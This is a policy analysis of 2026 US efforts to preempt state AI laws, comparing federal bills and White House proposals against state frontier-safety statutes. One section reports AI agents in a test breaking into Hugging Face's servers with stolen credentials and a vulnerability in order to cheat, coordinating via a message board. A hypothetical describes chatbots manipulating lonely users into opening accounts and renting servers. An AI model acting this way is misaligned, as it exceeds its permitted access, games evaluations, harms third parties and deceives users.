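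States would keep their zoning powers over data centers and their rules on how their own agencies use AI. The framework is less clear on child safety. The December order exempted state AI laws on child safety, but the framework protects only "generally applicable laws protecting children". Kraus notes that on one reading, Congress could preempt child-safety laws written specifically for AI. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act is one such law.

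In return, if minors were likely to use an AI service, Congress would require it to check ages and reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. Congress would also give parents more control over their children's accounts, keep data centers from raising household electricity bills, and consider protecting people from AI copies of their voice or likeness. On frontier risk, the White House wanted national security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand advanced models. It proposed no duties for the developers of those models and opposed any new federal body with power to write AI rules.

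The framework would therefore remove both state consumer AI laws and state frontier safety rules, which the trades treat separately, without replacing either. It resembles the 2025 moratorium with child-safety rules added. Just Security calls what the framework offers in return "remarkably little" and notes that it includes no safety evaluation of frontier models before release.

Supporters see the short list as an advantage. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* praises the decision not to create a new regulator and argues that confusing and contradictory state laws could become unsustainable for American AI companies. Kratsios said innovators needed a certainty that "only Congress can provide", according to Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026). He also signaled that the White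 House would bargain, saying that preemption would involve concessions, according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take'* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson and Ted Cruz backed the framework, and Maria Cantwell said it "identifies key areas to address".

### Which state laws the administration went after first

The report that the White House wanted consumer AI laws preempted first seems to trace back to the signing of the December order. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the lawsuits would target the most burdensome rules. He called Colorado's law "probably the most excessive" and was unsure whether the administration would challenge California or New York, Insurance Journal reported. His comments were about which states to sue, not which laws Congress should preempt. Neither the order nor the framework sets a sequence for preemption.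 The White House also said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

In Republican states, the administration focused on opposing frontier AI bills. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, had written HB 286, which used the same computing threshold as SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and it would have allowed whistleblowers to sue. On February 12, 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

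White House officials then contacted Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee, whose bills also resembled the California and New York laws. Legislators in both states narrowed their bills to cover only chatbots, according to Axios' *White House leans on GOP states over AI rules* (2026). Ken Yager, the sponsor in Tennessee, told a committee on April 7 that he had changed his bill at the White House's suggestion. He said it would no longer regulate a company "simply because they are a frontier developer" and would apply only to chatbots.

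The changes in Nebraska and Tennessee removed the frontier rules but kept the rules on how chatbots treat their users, the reverse of a consumer-law trade. A person familiar with the outreach told Axios that it was part of broader conversations with states about the president's priorities, but other sources considered it inappropriate pressure.

In court, though, the administration began with a consumer law. xAI sued Colorado in federal court on April 9, 2026 to block the 2024 act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it until it could rule on xAI's request for an injunction. In May, before the court had decided whether the act was lawful, the legislature replaced it with SB 189.

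The administration got most of what it wanted from Colorado in about five weeks, but it won no precedent it could use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Jung thinks later cases will be harder. Each suit can attack only one law, the challenger must prove that law invalid, and in Colorado the Justice Department relied on a private company to sue first. The Associated Press could report in June that it saw no sign of the White House going to court against a state because the Justice Department had by then joined a suit but had not started one.

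SB 189 also gives the administration less to challenge under its theory. The 2024 act required companies to guard against discriminatory results, which the administration could describe as altering a model's output. The new law mostly requires employers to tell applicants about the software and offer a human review, and neither duty changes how the model ranks applicants. The privacy group EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

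The FTC has pursued the theory anyway. On July 1 its commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a law like Colorado's original act wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast. A policy statement mostly tells the public how an agency reads the law, so a court would probably not treat this one as settling the matter, though a company challenging a state law could still cite it.

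### Senator Blackburn's package

In June 2026 the White House began to discuss specific concessions in exchange for preemption. Marsha Blackburn, whose change of mind had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, led the negotiations. She had already published a draft called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would preempt state laws that conflicted with it but keep any state child-safety law that gave minors more protection. The draft was also much stricter with technology companies than the framework because it would create a duty of care for chatbot developers and bar minors from using AI companions.

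According to Axios' *White House, Hill relaunch effort to block state AI laws* (2026), the new package contained three things Blackburn wanted:

- the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to reduce harms to children;
- the NO FAKES Act, which would let people sue over unauthorized digital copies of their voice or likeness;
- age verification requirements.

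The fullest account of the talks is a Politico report, *White House's new push to block state AI laws* (2026). On Monday, June 8, Kratsios and other officials met four groups, most of them conservative, that campaign for child safety or against sexual exploitation. They separately met technology companies including Apple, Meta, Google and xAI. Jon Schweppe of the American Principles Project, who attended one of the meetings, said the White House understood that "a robust kid safety package is how you get to preemption". He thought officials were looking for something that could win 60 votes in the Senate.

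Politico reported that the White House had not settled how much state law the package would preempt. Blackburn's spokesperson said it would only stop states from legislating on the "same subject matter" as the package. Under this kind of matched preemption, a state law on checking users' ages might be overridden, but Colorado's hiring rules and California's frontier rules would stand. Schweppe's impression was that the White House plan would override most state rules on children and technology, and his side wanted strong federal rules on the same topics in exchange. Others feared that officials would trade the child-safety bills for preemption of state AI laws generally.

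Under the broad version, the states might lose both SB 189 and SB 53, and Congress would enact child-safety law in return, instead of the frontier safety rules it would enact in a consumer-law trade. The rejected applicant in Denver would lose her notice under either deal, but the broad version would add no protection against a model that could help make a bioweapon.

| Proposal | State laws that go | State laws that stay | What Congress enacts |
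|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 framework | Laws on AI development; laws that unduly burden AI use; penalties on developers for others' crimes | Generally applicable laws; data center zoning; rules on the state's own use of AI | Child-safety rules; no duties on frontier developers |
| Blackburn's package, as her office described it | Laws on the subjects in the package | Other state AI laws, including SB 189 and SB 53 | Kids Online Safety Act, NO FAKES Act, age verification |
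| Blackburn's package, as critics feared | A wide range of state AI laws | Never settled | The same three |
| Consumer-law trade | Consumer AI laws | Generally applicable laws, and frontier safety laws if the federal rules are a floor | Frontier safety rules |

The child-safety groups also asked for the GUARD Act, a bill that would regulate chatbots to protect children. Under Blackburn's same-subject rule, adding chatbots to the package would also have overridden state chatbot laws, so the groups would have needed the federal version to be at least as strong as Colorado's or Idaho's.

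The deal made some political sense. Blackburn had rejected the moratorium because Congress had not protected children or privacy, and this package addressed her concern about children. Voters also care far more about chatbots and children than about frontier risk, as Leicht had predicted. Cruz had promised the month before that the Senate would pass the Kids Online Safety Act again, according to IAPP's *The plan to trade kids safety rules for AI preemption*.

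But the package divided the groups whose support it needed. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* that free speech groups objected. In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, written for the free-market James Madison Institute, Loesel (2026) described the deal as trading "free expression online for free markets". The companies wanted preemption but disagreed about a bill requiring app stores to verify ages, which Meta supported and Apple and Google opposed. One conservative advocate told Politico it was "not normal" to trade a child-safety bill for anything broader than preemption on child safety. Trahan thought the effort sounded partisan and had no chance of passing.

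A White House official said "nothing was agreed to" at the June 8 meetings. Congress continued work on the child-safety measures separately. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the NO FAKES Act on June 18, according to Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026). On June 29 the House passed its own child-safety package by a wide margin, but some of its measures differed from the Senate's versions, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026).

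### Acting on frontier risk without a statute

While the administration opposed state frontier bills, it was handling frontier models case by case. After Anthropic announced Mythos in April, officials intervened in its deployment without specific legal authority. In early June, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that includes voluntary testing of frontier models before release. Axios reported that the White House was still consulting companies the following week about what the benchmarks should look like.

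Then, on June 12, came the export controls that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 altogether, though they barred only foreign nationals from using it.

Neither tool suits the job. A developer can decline a voluntary test, and the developer whose model most needs testing may be the most likely to decline. If a developer volunteers and the test shows that its model can help someone make a virus more contagious, a voluntary scheme doesn't require it to hold the model back. The government would then have to persuade the company or look for some other power.

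Export controls are a power of that kind, but they exist to keep technology from foreigners. Americans also lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic could not in practice exclude only foreign users. A developer that could check every user's nationality might have complied and kept serving Americans, including any who were planning an attack. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would instead depend on how dangerous the model was, and would give the company a hearing and eventually review by a judge.

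Case-by-case action is also unpredictable for other developers. They cannot learn from the Fable 5 episode what their own models must not do, because no rule set the threshold. A later president can revoke the testing order. Developers also get no relief from state law in return, because an executive order cannot preempt SB 53.

The administration defended its approach in the March framework by arguing that existing agencies with subject expertise, together with industry standards, should handle AI, and that a new rulemaking body was unnecessary. On frontier models, Kratsios said that national security agencies needed "the expertise and the skills" to evaluate them. It is reasonable for these agencies to do the testing, since they have classified knowledge that no state has, but that does not explain why the tests should be optional.

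The better defense is that in June 2026 Congress had not passed a law for dealing with a dangerous model, so the president had to improvise or do nothing. Officials who believed that Fable 5 was dangerous could not reasonably wait for the House to finish a bill. This justifies the improvising better than it justifies the earlier policy, because three months before, the White House had sent Congress a list of the AI laws it wanted, and the list did not include power over a dangerous model. Kraus had already noticed some tension between the framework, which asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI companies over content, and the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

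### Objections from the states

The White House has had trouble with state legislators in both parties. Fifty Republican state lawmakers had signed a letter in the dispute by early March, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). One of them, Thad Claggett of Ohio, said he knew Congress found new technology difficult and that states would keep protecting their people. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said preemption without a broader federal framework would be an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

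On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, Fiefia among them, signed a letter opposing the three-year limit on state laws in the Great American AI Act draft. They warned that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize" the limit in court. That warning applies more strongly to the White House framework, because its phrase "undue burdens" is much vaguer than the House draft's "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Bullock and his critics already disagree about what the House phrase means.

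Democrats in California, New York and Colorado, states whose laws the framework would have weakened, criticized it within hours, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026). Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* reported that Democrats in both chambers of Congress announced a bill to repeal the December order. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored Illinois's frontier bill, dismissed Trump's threats, saying, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." Her bill passed with nearly unanimous support, so most Republican legislators in Illinois must have voted for it.

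The pressure worked in some places. Utah has no frontier safety law, and Nebraska's and Tennessee's bills became chatbot bills. All three states with frontier safety laws had Democratic governors willing to sign them. Republican legislators outside Washington were also interested in such laws, but the White House's intervention has made frontier safety look more partisan than it was. That may make it harder to find Republican senators who want a federal floor. Fiefia, who wrote Utah's bill, still beat a sitting state senator in the June Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, though voters may have had other reasons for choosing him.

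### Where the White House efforts stand

By the end of November 2026, the administration had an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement, but Congress had not enacted any of the administration's proposals or Blackburn's package. xAI's suit had led to a pause in enforcement of Colorado's act but no ruling on whether the act was valid.

The White House will have less to bargain with once Democrats control both chambers in January. Child safety legislation would be an especially weak offer in exchange for preemption, because many Democrats already support such bills and could bring them to a vote without it. To block them, Trump would have to veto protections for children that his own framework had asked Congress to pass.

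## Comparing the trades in three test situations

The proposals are hard to compare clause by clause because each would remove a different set of state laws. It is easier to compare who could act, and with what power, in the same three situations: a developer publishes an almost empty safety framework, a federal agency does not enforce the law, and a danger that no statute names appears in 2028.

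The comparison covers six arrangements:

- no deal, in which Congress does nothing and the California, New York and Illinois laws apply;
- Ball's 2025 bill;
- the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act;
- the July 2026 FRONTIER Act;
- Trahan's November revisions to that act, which would let states exceed the federal rules;
- the White House package, meaning the March framework plus the child-safety laws that officials discussed in June.

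Blackburn's office described a narrower package that would leave state frontier laws alone, and on these tests it would work like no deal.

Assume that each federal version became law on January 1, 2027, and that courts read the bar on "new" state obligations in Ball's bill and the July bill as covering existing state laws. That reading is likely for the July bill and uncertain for Ball's.

### An almost empty safety framework

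By December 2026, California had been enforcing SB 53 for eleven months, long enough to give some idea of what a duty to publish achieves without a standard of quality. Bullock cites xAI's framework as an example of a bare one. It gives only a cursory account of the company's precautions, although xAI's founder, Elon Musk, often warns in public about the existential risks of superintelligence. Bullock thinks the framework still satisfies SB 53, and he sees no realistic way for California to make xAI publish as much as its competitors do.

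The law's penalties explain why. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a large developer can owe a civil penalty for failing to publish a compliant document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue. A developer that covers every required topic in a vague sentence or two arguably owes no penalty.

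A vague framework is also harder to violate. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against a model going rogue once the model posed a high cybersecurity risk. The group said GPT-5.3-Codex posed such a risk and that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy.

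OpenAI was open to this accusation because it had made a specific written commitment. xAI has promised so little that a watchdog would struggle to find a broken promise. A cautious lawyer might well advise a developer to publish less for this reason. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but California does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53 since then.

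Specific commitments can do some good. In August, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. According to Fortune, the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. A company whose framework contains no thresholds has not said at what point it will stop.

The most serious incident of SB 53's first year was the attack on Hugging Face, which came to light in July. During an internal cybersecurity test with reduced guardrails, OpenAI's models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to get into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information that would let them cheat, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*. About 1,200 agents found a message board the models were using to coordinate, and 700 of them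 joined the attack, Mission Local reported. Researchers had caught models cheating on tests before, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that this time the models harmed an uninvolved company before OpenAI had finished testing them.

OpenAI did not have to report any of this to California. At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lawmakers chose that limit in 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists it among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removing contractors from the whistleblower protections.

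There may be other incidents the public does not know about. California's first yearly summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

State officials have mostly relied on older, broader laws. On August 4 a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. Their letter, *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), quotes reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the volume of evaluations. Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the three state frontier laws, called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, which suggests they did not think their own laws were enough.

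Without a deal, California's attorney general could act against an empty framework only if it omitted a required topic or contained a false statement. New York could do more, because its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules from January 2027 and might set a minimum level of detail. Bullock doubts, though, that a state financial regulator could police California software companies as closely as a federal department could. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will check whether each developer has followed its own framework. A developer with an empty framework should easily pass that check, but the auditors will also assess its internal controls.

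Ball's bill would require a framework to cover additional topics, including when the developer would stop training a model. But a developer could address each one briefly. The FTC would probably have to show deception before it could act, and a framework that made no promises would not be deceptive.

The two House texts do much better. Under the June draft, the Commerce Department could write rules setting a minimum quality for frameworks, and an IVO, a licensed outside assessor, would judge whether the developer's precautions were adequate. The July bill would require the department to set minimum requirements and review them every year, but only the largest developers would have an IVO. Other large developers would have a compliance auditor, who would check whether the company followed its own framework. Smaller frontier developers would need neither a framework nor an audit.

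The July bill also has a small drafting gap. Under the House text, fines apply to violations of the section that lists what a framework must cover, but that section does not require a framework to meet Commerce's minimum requirements. The summary from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the bill as if it did. A court would probably read the two parts together, but adding one clause would remove the doubt.

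Under Trahan's November revisions, officials could order the developer to rewrite the document, and a state could demand more than Commerce did. The White House package doesn't require developers to publish a framework and would probably override California's requirement, so nobody could order a rewrite, and xAI could take down even its short framework.

### A federal agency that does not enforce

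The federal proposals did better on that test mainly because Commerce Department staff would write good rules. Bullock thinks this is very valuable. He argues that AI could have extremely serious national security consequences within ten years, and possibly within two, and that only the federal government has the expertise, money and constitutional authority to regulate it in a crisis. Because an agency cannot acquire that competence in a few months, he thinks Congress should start building it now.

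For comparison, he points to Illinois, whose audit law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules, so a few general phrases, such as "generally accepted auditing standards", will have to define the whole system. He praises the law's design but doubts the state's capacity to run it. A federal agency could license the auditors, set conflict-of-interest rules and say what a proper assessment includes.

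All of this assumes that the Commerce Department is willing to act. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has signaled skepticism about AI safety, and Bullock noted in July that Lutnick's public views, unlike those of some other cabinet members, had not shifted after Mythos. The department is also short of staff. The essay *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left CAISI. The July bill would bypass CAISI in favor of a new, unfunded office with no special power to hire experts. The secretary would have to find someone to run the office before it could write rules that are due within 180 days. The essay predicts that the office will be "unprepared" and "underpowered".

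Bullock replies that even a neglected law would give officials legal powers they could use once they wanted to. That could happen quickly, since the administration went from dismissing such risks to forcing Fable 5 off the market within about two months of the Mythos announcement. But as soon as the July bill became law, it would stop states from acting, and their residents would lose protection while they waited for federal officials to take an interest. The present administration will run the Commerce Department until January 2029.

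Suppose the department simply did nothing under the July bill. Some of the bill would still work:

- Large developers would have to publish and follow a framework, and hire a compliance auditor, by January 1, 2028. The statute imposes these duties directly, with no need for a rule.
- State attorneys general could sue over a violation, seek up to $1 million a day and ask a court to order compliance.
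- Developers would still have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours about an incident that put lives at imminent risk.

Other parts of the bill depend on Commerce acting. The largest developers need to hire an IVO only after Commerce has licensed one, so an official could postpone the assessments forever by never issuing a license. Ordinary incident reports go through a channel that Commerce has to set up. Only the secretary could issue an emergency order, and the bill makes those orders the only way to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so no other federal agency could step in on that ground. The president could replace the secretary, so this dependence would matter most when neither wanted to act.

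The state attorneys general may be an unreliable backstop. Only those who have opted in to receive federal reports may sue, and they opt in under regulations that Commerce is allowed, but not required, to write. If Commerce never wrote them, a developer could argue that no state had properly opted in and that only the US attorney general could sue. A judge might reject the argument, because accepting it would let an agency cancel a power that Congress gave to the states. The sponsors could avoid the question by letting states opt in by letter.

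As under the June draft, a federal lawsuit would suspend a state suit over the same violations, and a cheap settlement would probably end both. The states' power to enforce therefore offers protection if the Justice Department does not sue, but little if it sues and settles on lenient terms.

The June draft has the same weaknesses. Its extra money for CAISI would help only if the agency were willing to act. Under Ball's bill, developers would still publish their frameworks even if the FTC ignored them, but until 2030 states could use only their general laws against a developer that published nothing useful. The White House package has no frontier duties for an agency to enforce, and states could not write their own.

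The states do best on this test if they keep their own laws, as they would under no deal or the November revisions. The revisions would add a federal regulator to the state enforcers, and its head would need Senate confirmation, so senators could question the nominee about enforcement before the appointment. State enforcement is vulnerable too, because in California it depends on one elected official, whose office has been slow to use SB 53. But from January, a developer that sells nationally will also have to satisfy New York and Illinois, so enforcement would stop entirely only if all three states failed to act at once.

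Congress therefore has less need to choose between federal capacity and state authority than the trades suggest. It could fund an expert regulator and leave SB 53 in force. Sponsors include preemption to win votes, and it would not make the new agency work better.

### A danger in 2028 that no statute names

Suppose that in 2028 several chatbots turn out to be persuading lonely users to run errands for them, such as opening bank accounts and renting servers. No single incident threatens 50 lives or $1 billion in property, so the behavior falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53 and in the July bill. A state wants developers to test for this behavior before release, publish the results and hold back any model that fails.

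With no deal, the state could pass that law, and no federal statute would block it. Developers would probably challenge it as a burden on interstate commerce, and the Justice Department might join them, as it did in Colorado.

Ball's bill would make the law vulnerable until 2030. It bars new duties on developers in four areas, including "mental health", a category Bullock thought much too broad. A law to protect lonely people from manipulation is close enough to mental health that a developer could argue the bill bars it. The duty to publish test results would almost certainly be a forbidden disclosure mandate.

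The June draft would block the state more clearly, because it defines model development to include deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Until 2030 the state could regulate only the service, for instance by requiring chatbot companies to warn users or monitor conversations for signs of the behavior.

The July bill would permit most of the law. It bars state rules on disclosure and outside auditing only where they concern catastrophic risk, which does not include this danger, and it does not cover testing or release. To block the publication duty, a developer would have to argue in court that its own chatbot posed a catastrophic risk. That argument could hurt the developer, because the commerce secretary could then consider suspending the model. The only requirement the bill would clearly block is incident reporting by developers, because that part of the bill covers safety incidents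 of every kind.

The July bill would give the state less power over a new danger that could kill thousands of people than over a smaller one. The state could still forbid the release of a dangerous model, but it could not require a developer to disclose anything about the risk or let an outside auditor in. The November revisions would let the state do all three, whatever the size of the danger. The White House package would bar the state from regulating AI development and leave it mostly with laws that apply to everyone.

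Bullock thinks losing such future laws matters more than losing existing ones. He describes SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as a foundation for later efforts. He expects states to pass laws from 2027 to 2029 that would have been politically unrealistic in 2026, as models improve and their risks become harder to deny. A federal law that blocked those state laws could lock in a framework designed for weaker models.

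The record gives this forecast some support. The three frontier safety laws came within ten months of each other, and the latest, in Illinois, added audits. Newsom signed two more bills in 2026, on independent evaluation and on AI auditors. But legislatures also weaken bills before passing them. California cut SB 53's maximum penalty by 90% before enacting it, New York rewrote the RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, and White House pressure helped turn the Nebraska and Tennessee bills into chatbot laws. States would be free to respond to the danger of 2028, though some might respond weakly.

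Supporters of preemption can point out that Congress may amend its own law at any time, and that a federal amendment would protect people in all fifty states. A federal answer would be better for a danger that crosses state lines, but it can take years. Congress overrode Vermont's food-labeling law within a month of its taking effect, when an industry wanted relief. It took twelve years to close a gap that a court had found in the federal power to approve electricity lines, a change that helped no industry as obviously.

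Federal officials could not fill the gap in the meantime. The July bill would have them review the minimum requirements for frameworks every year, but those frameworks deal only with catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. Officials could not add dangers outside that definition, and they could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them.

Congress has done nothing so far, so it matters a good deal what happens under each proposal if it continues to do nothing. The June draft would return power to the states in 2030. The July bill would never return it, and the White House has proposed no end date. The November revisions would not take that power from the states.

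| Arrangement | Almost empty framework | Idle federal agency | New danger in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | California can sue over a missing topic or false statement; New York can write rules | Three states enforce their own laws | Any state can legislate, subject to court challenge |
| Ball's bill | FTC can act if it shows deception | States have only general law until 2030 | State rules on developers at risk until 2030 |
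| June draft | Commerce can set quality rules; IVOs judge precautions | State attorneys general who opt in can sue; no IVO assessments | States cannot regulate model development until 2030 |
| July FRONTIER Act | Commerce must set minimum requirements; IVOs judge the largest developers | State attorneys general can sue if they can opt in; no IVO assessments or emergency orders | States can require tests and block releases; no incident reports, and no disclosure or audits on catastrophic risk |
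| November revisions | As in July, and officials can order a rewrite; states can demand more | State laws remain in force | States can pass stronger laws |
| White House package | Nobody can act | No frontier duties to enforce; states barred | States cannot regulate AI development |

### What advanced-AI risk would lose with consumer AI laws

None of the six arrangements is a clean consumer-law trade, in which states would give up laws like Colorado's SB 189 and keep their frontier safety laws. If Congress enacted the November revisions and preempted consumer AI laws as well, the first two columns of the table would not change. Someone who cared only about catastrophic risk might lose nothing from that added preemption, depending on how consumer AI laws affect the companies that build the most advanced models.

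There is little sign that state consumer AI laws constrain frontier models. SB 189 will require software companies to describe their training data, their products' limitations and the harmful uses they know of, in connection with decisions about people. A developer could comply fully for a model that also explained how to make nerve gas. The original Colorado act went further by imposing a duty of care against discrimination, but the state replaced it before enforcing it, so nobody could observe whether it changed how developers trained or tested models.

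State actions involving frontier developers have relied mostly on general law. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack cited consumer-protection and privacy statutes. Florida has sued the company for deceptive practices, alleging that it concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. A consumer-law trade that exempted generally applicable laws would still allow both kinds of action, which makes the exemption more valuable to people worried about frontier risk than any AI-specific consumer law is.

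Enforcing consumer laws may still build skills that states need. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) describes a January 2026 letter, based on state criminal and civil law, telling xAI to stop its chatbot, Grok, from producing nonconsensual sexual images. A month later, Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program while his office investigated the company, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The same office enforces SB 53, and xAI is the company with the bare framework. Staff who learn how Grok works in a case about images will be better prepared to question xAI about bioweapons. This benefit is probably modest, and much of it would survive if Congress exempted general laws from preemption.

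The evidence that consumer AI laws burden frontier developers is also thin. Lehane says that a patchwork of state rules draws engineers away from safety work, and Ball says that the number of laws is distracting, but neither gives a figure for the burden of a consumer law. If laws like Colorado's were seriously slowing OpenAI or Google, those companies would presumably have asked Congress to remove them, but their requests concentrated on frontier rules. xAI is the exception, having sued over Colorado's 2024 act. Colorado has since dropped the parts of the act that would have burdened developers most, and what remains applies largely to employers, lenders and insurers. Removing it would give safety teams at the leading companies very little extra time.

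A larger problem could come from a danger that nobody has classified yet. The chatbots that recruit lonely users might turn out to be an early form of something much worse, but a legislature would first see them as a consumer issue. If Congress had barred states from passing AI-specific consumer laws, a developer could argue that a state's testing rule was a consumer law, and the state would have to prove that the rule was really about frontier safety. Cases like this are likely, because people tend to notice a model's bad behavior first in the products they use. A consumer-law trade limited to a narrow list of subjects, such as hiring, lending and pricing, would avoid most of the problem, but one that preempted "consumer AI laws" in general would not.

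Bullock's objection to the June draft's override of popular child-safety rules also applies to a consumer-law trade. Safety advocates would be trading away other groups' protections, and those groups would remember it the next time a frontier bill needed votes.

The summer of 2026 offers a rough test of this. In June, the consumer group Public Knowledge was among the critics of the Great American AI Act draft. The sponsors then narrowed preemption so that states kept their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, and the group endorsed the July bill. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the change answered the group's central concern. Other things changed between the two versions, and a sponsor's office has an interest in crediting this change. Even so, Public Knowledge publicly backed a bill about catastrophic risk after state consumer laws were removed from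 the trade. Leicht had thought such an alliance would be very hard to build.

Although the July bill's preemption was narrower, ARI still objected that it would override state frontier laws. Leicht's argument for accepting the political consequences also still applies, because an alliance that agrees on what to oppose may never back a frontier law. In autumn 2025, when no federal frontier bill with audits existed, there was at least an arguable case for accepting broad preemption to get one. Since July 2026, Congress has had a bill with audits and emergency powers that leaves Colorado's law in place. Advocates who traded away state consumer AI laws now would be giving them up for provisions the sponsors had already proposed without that concession.
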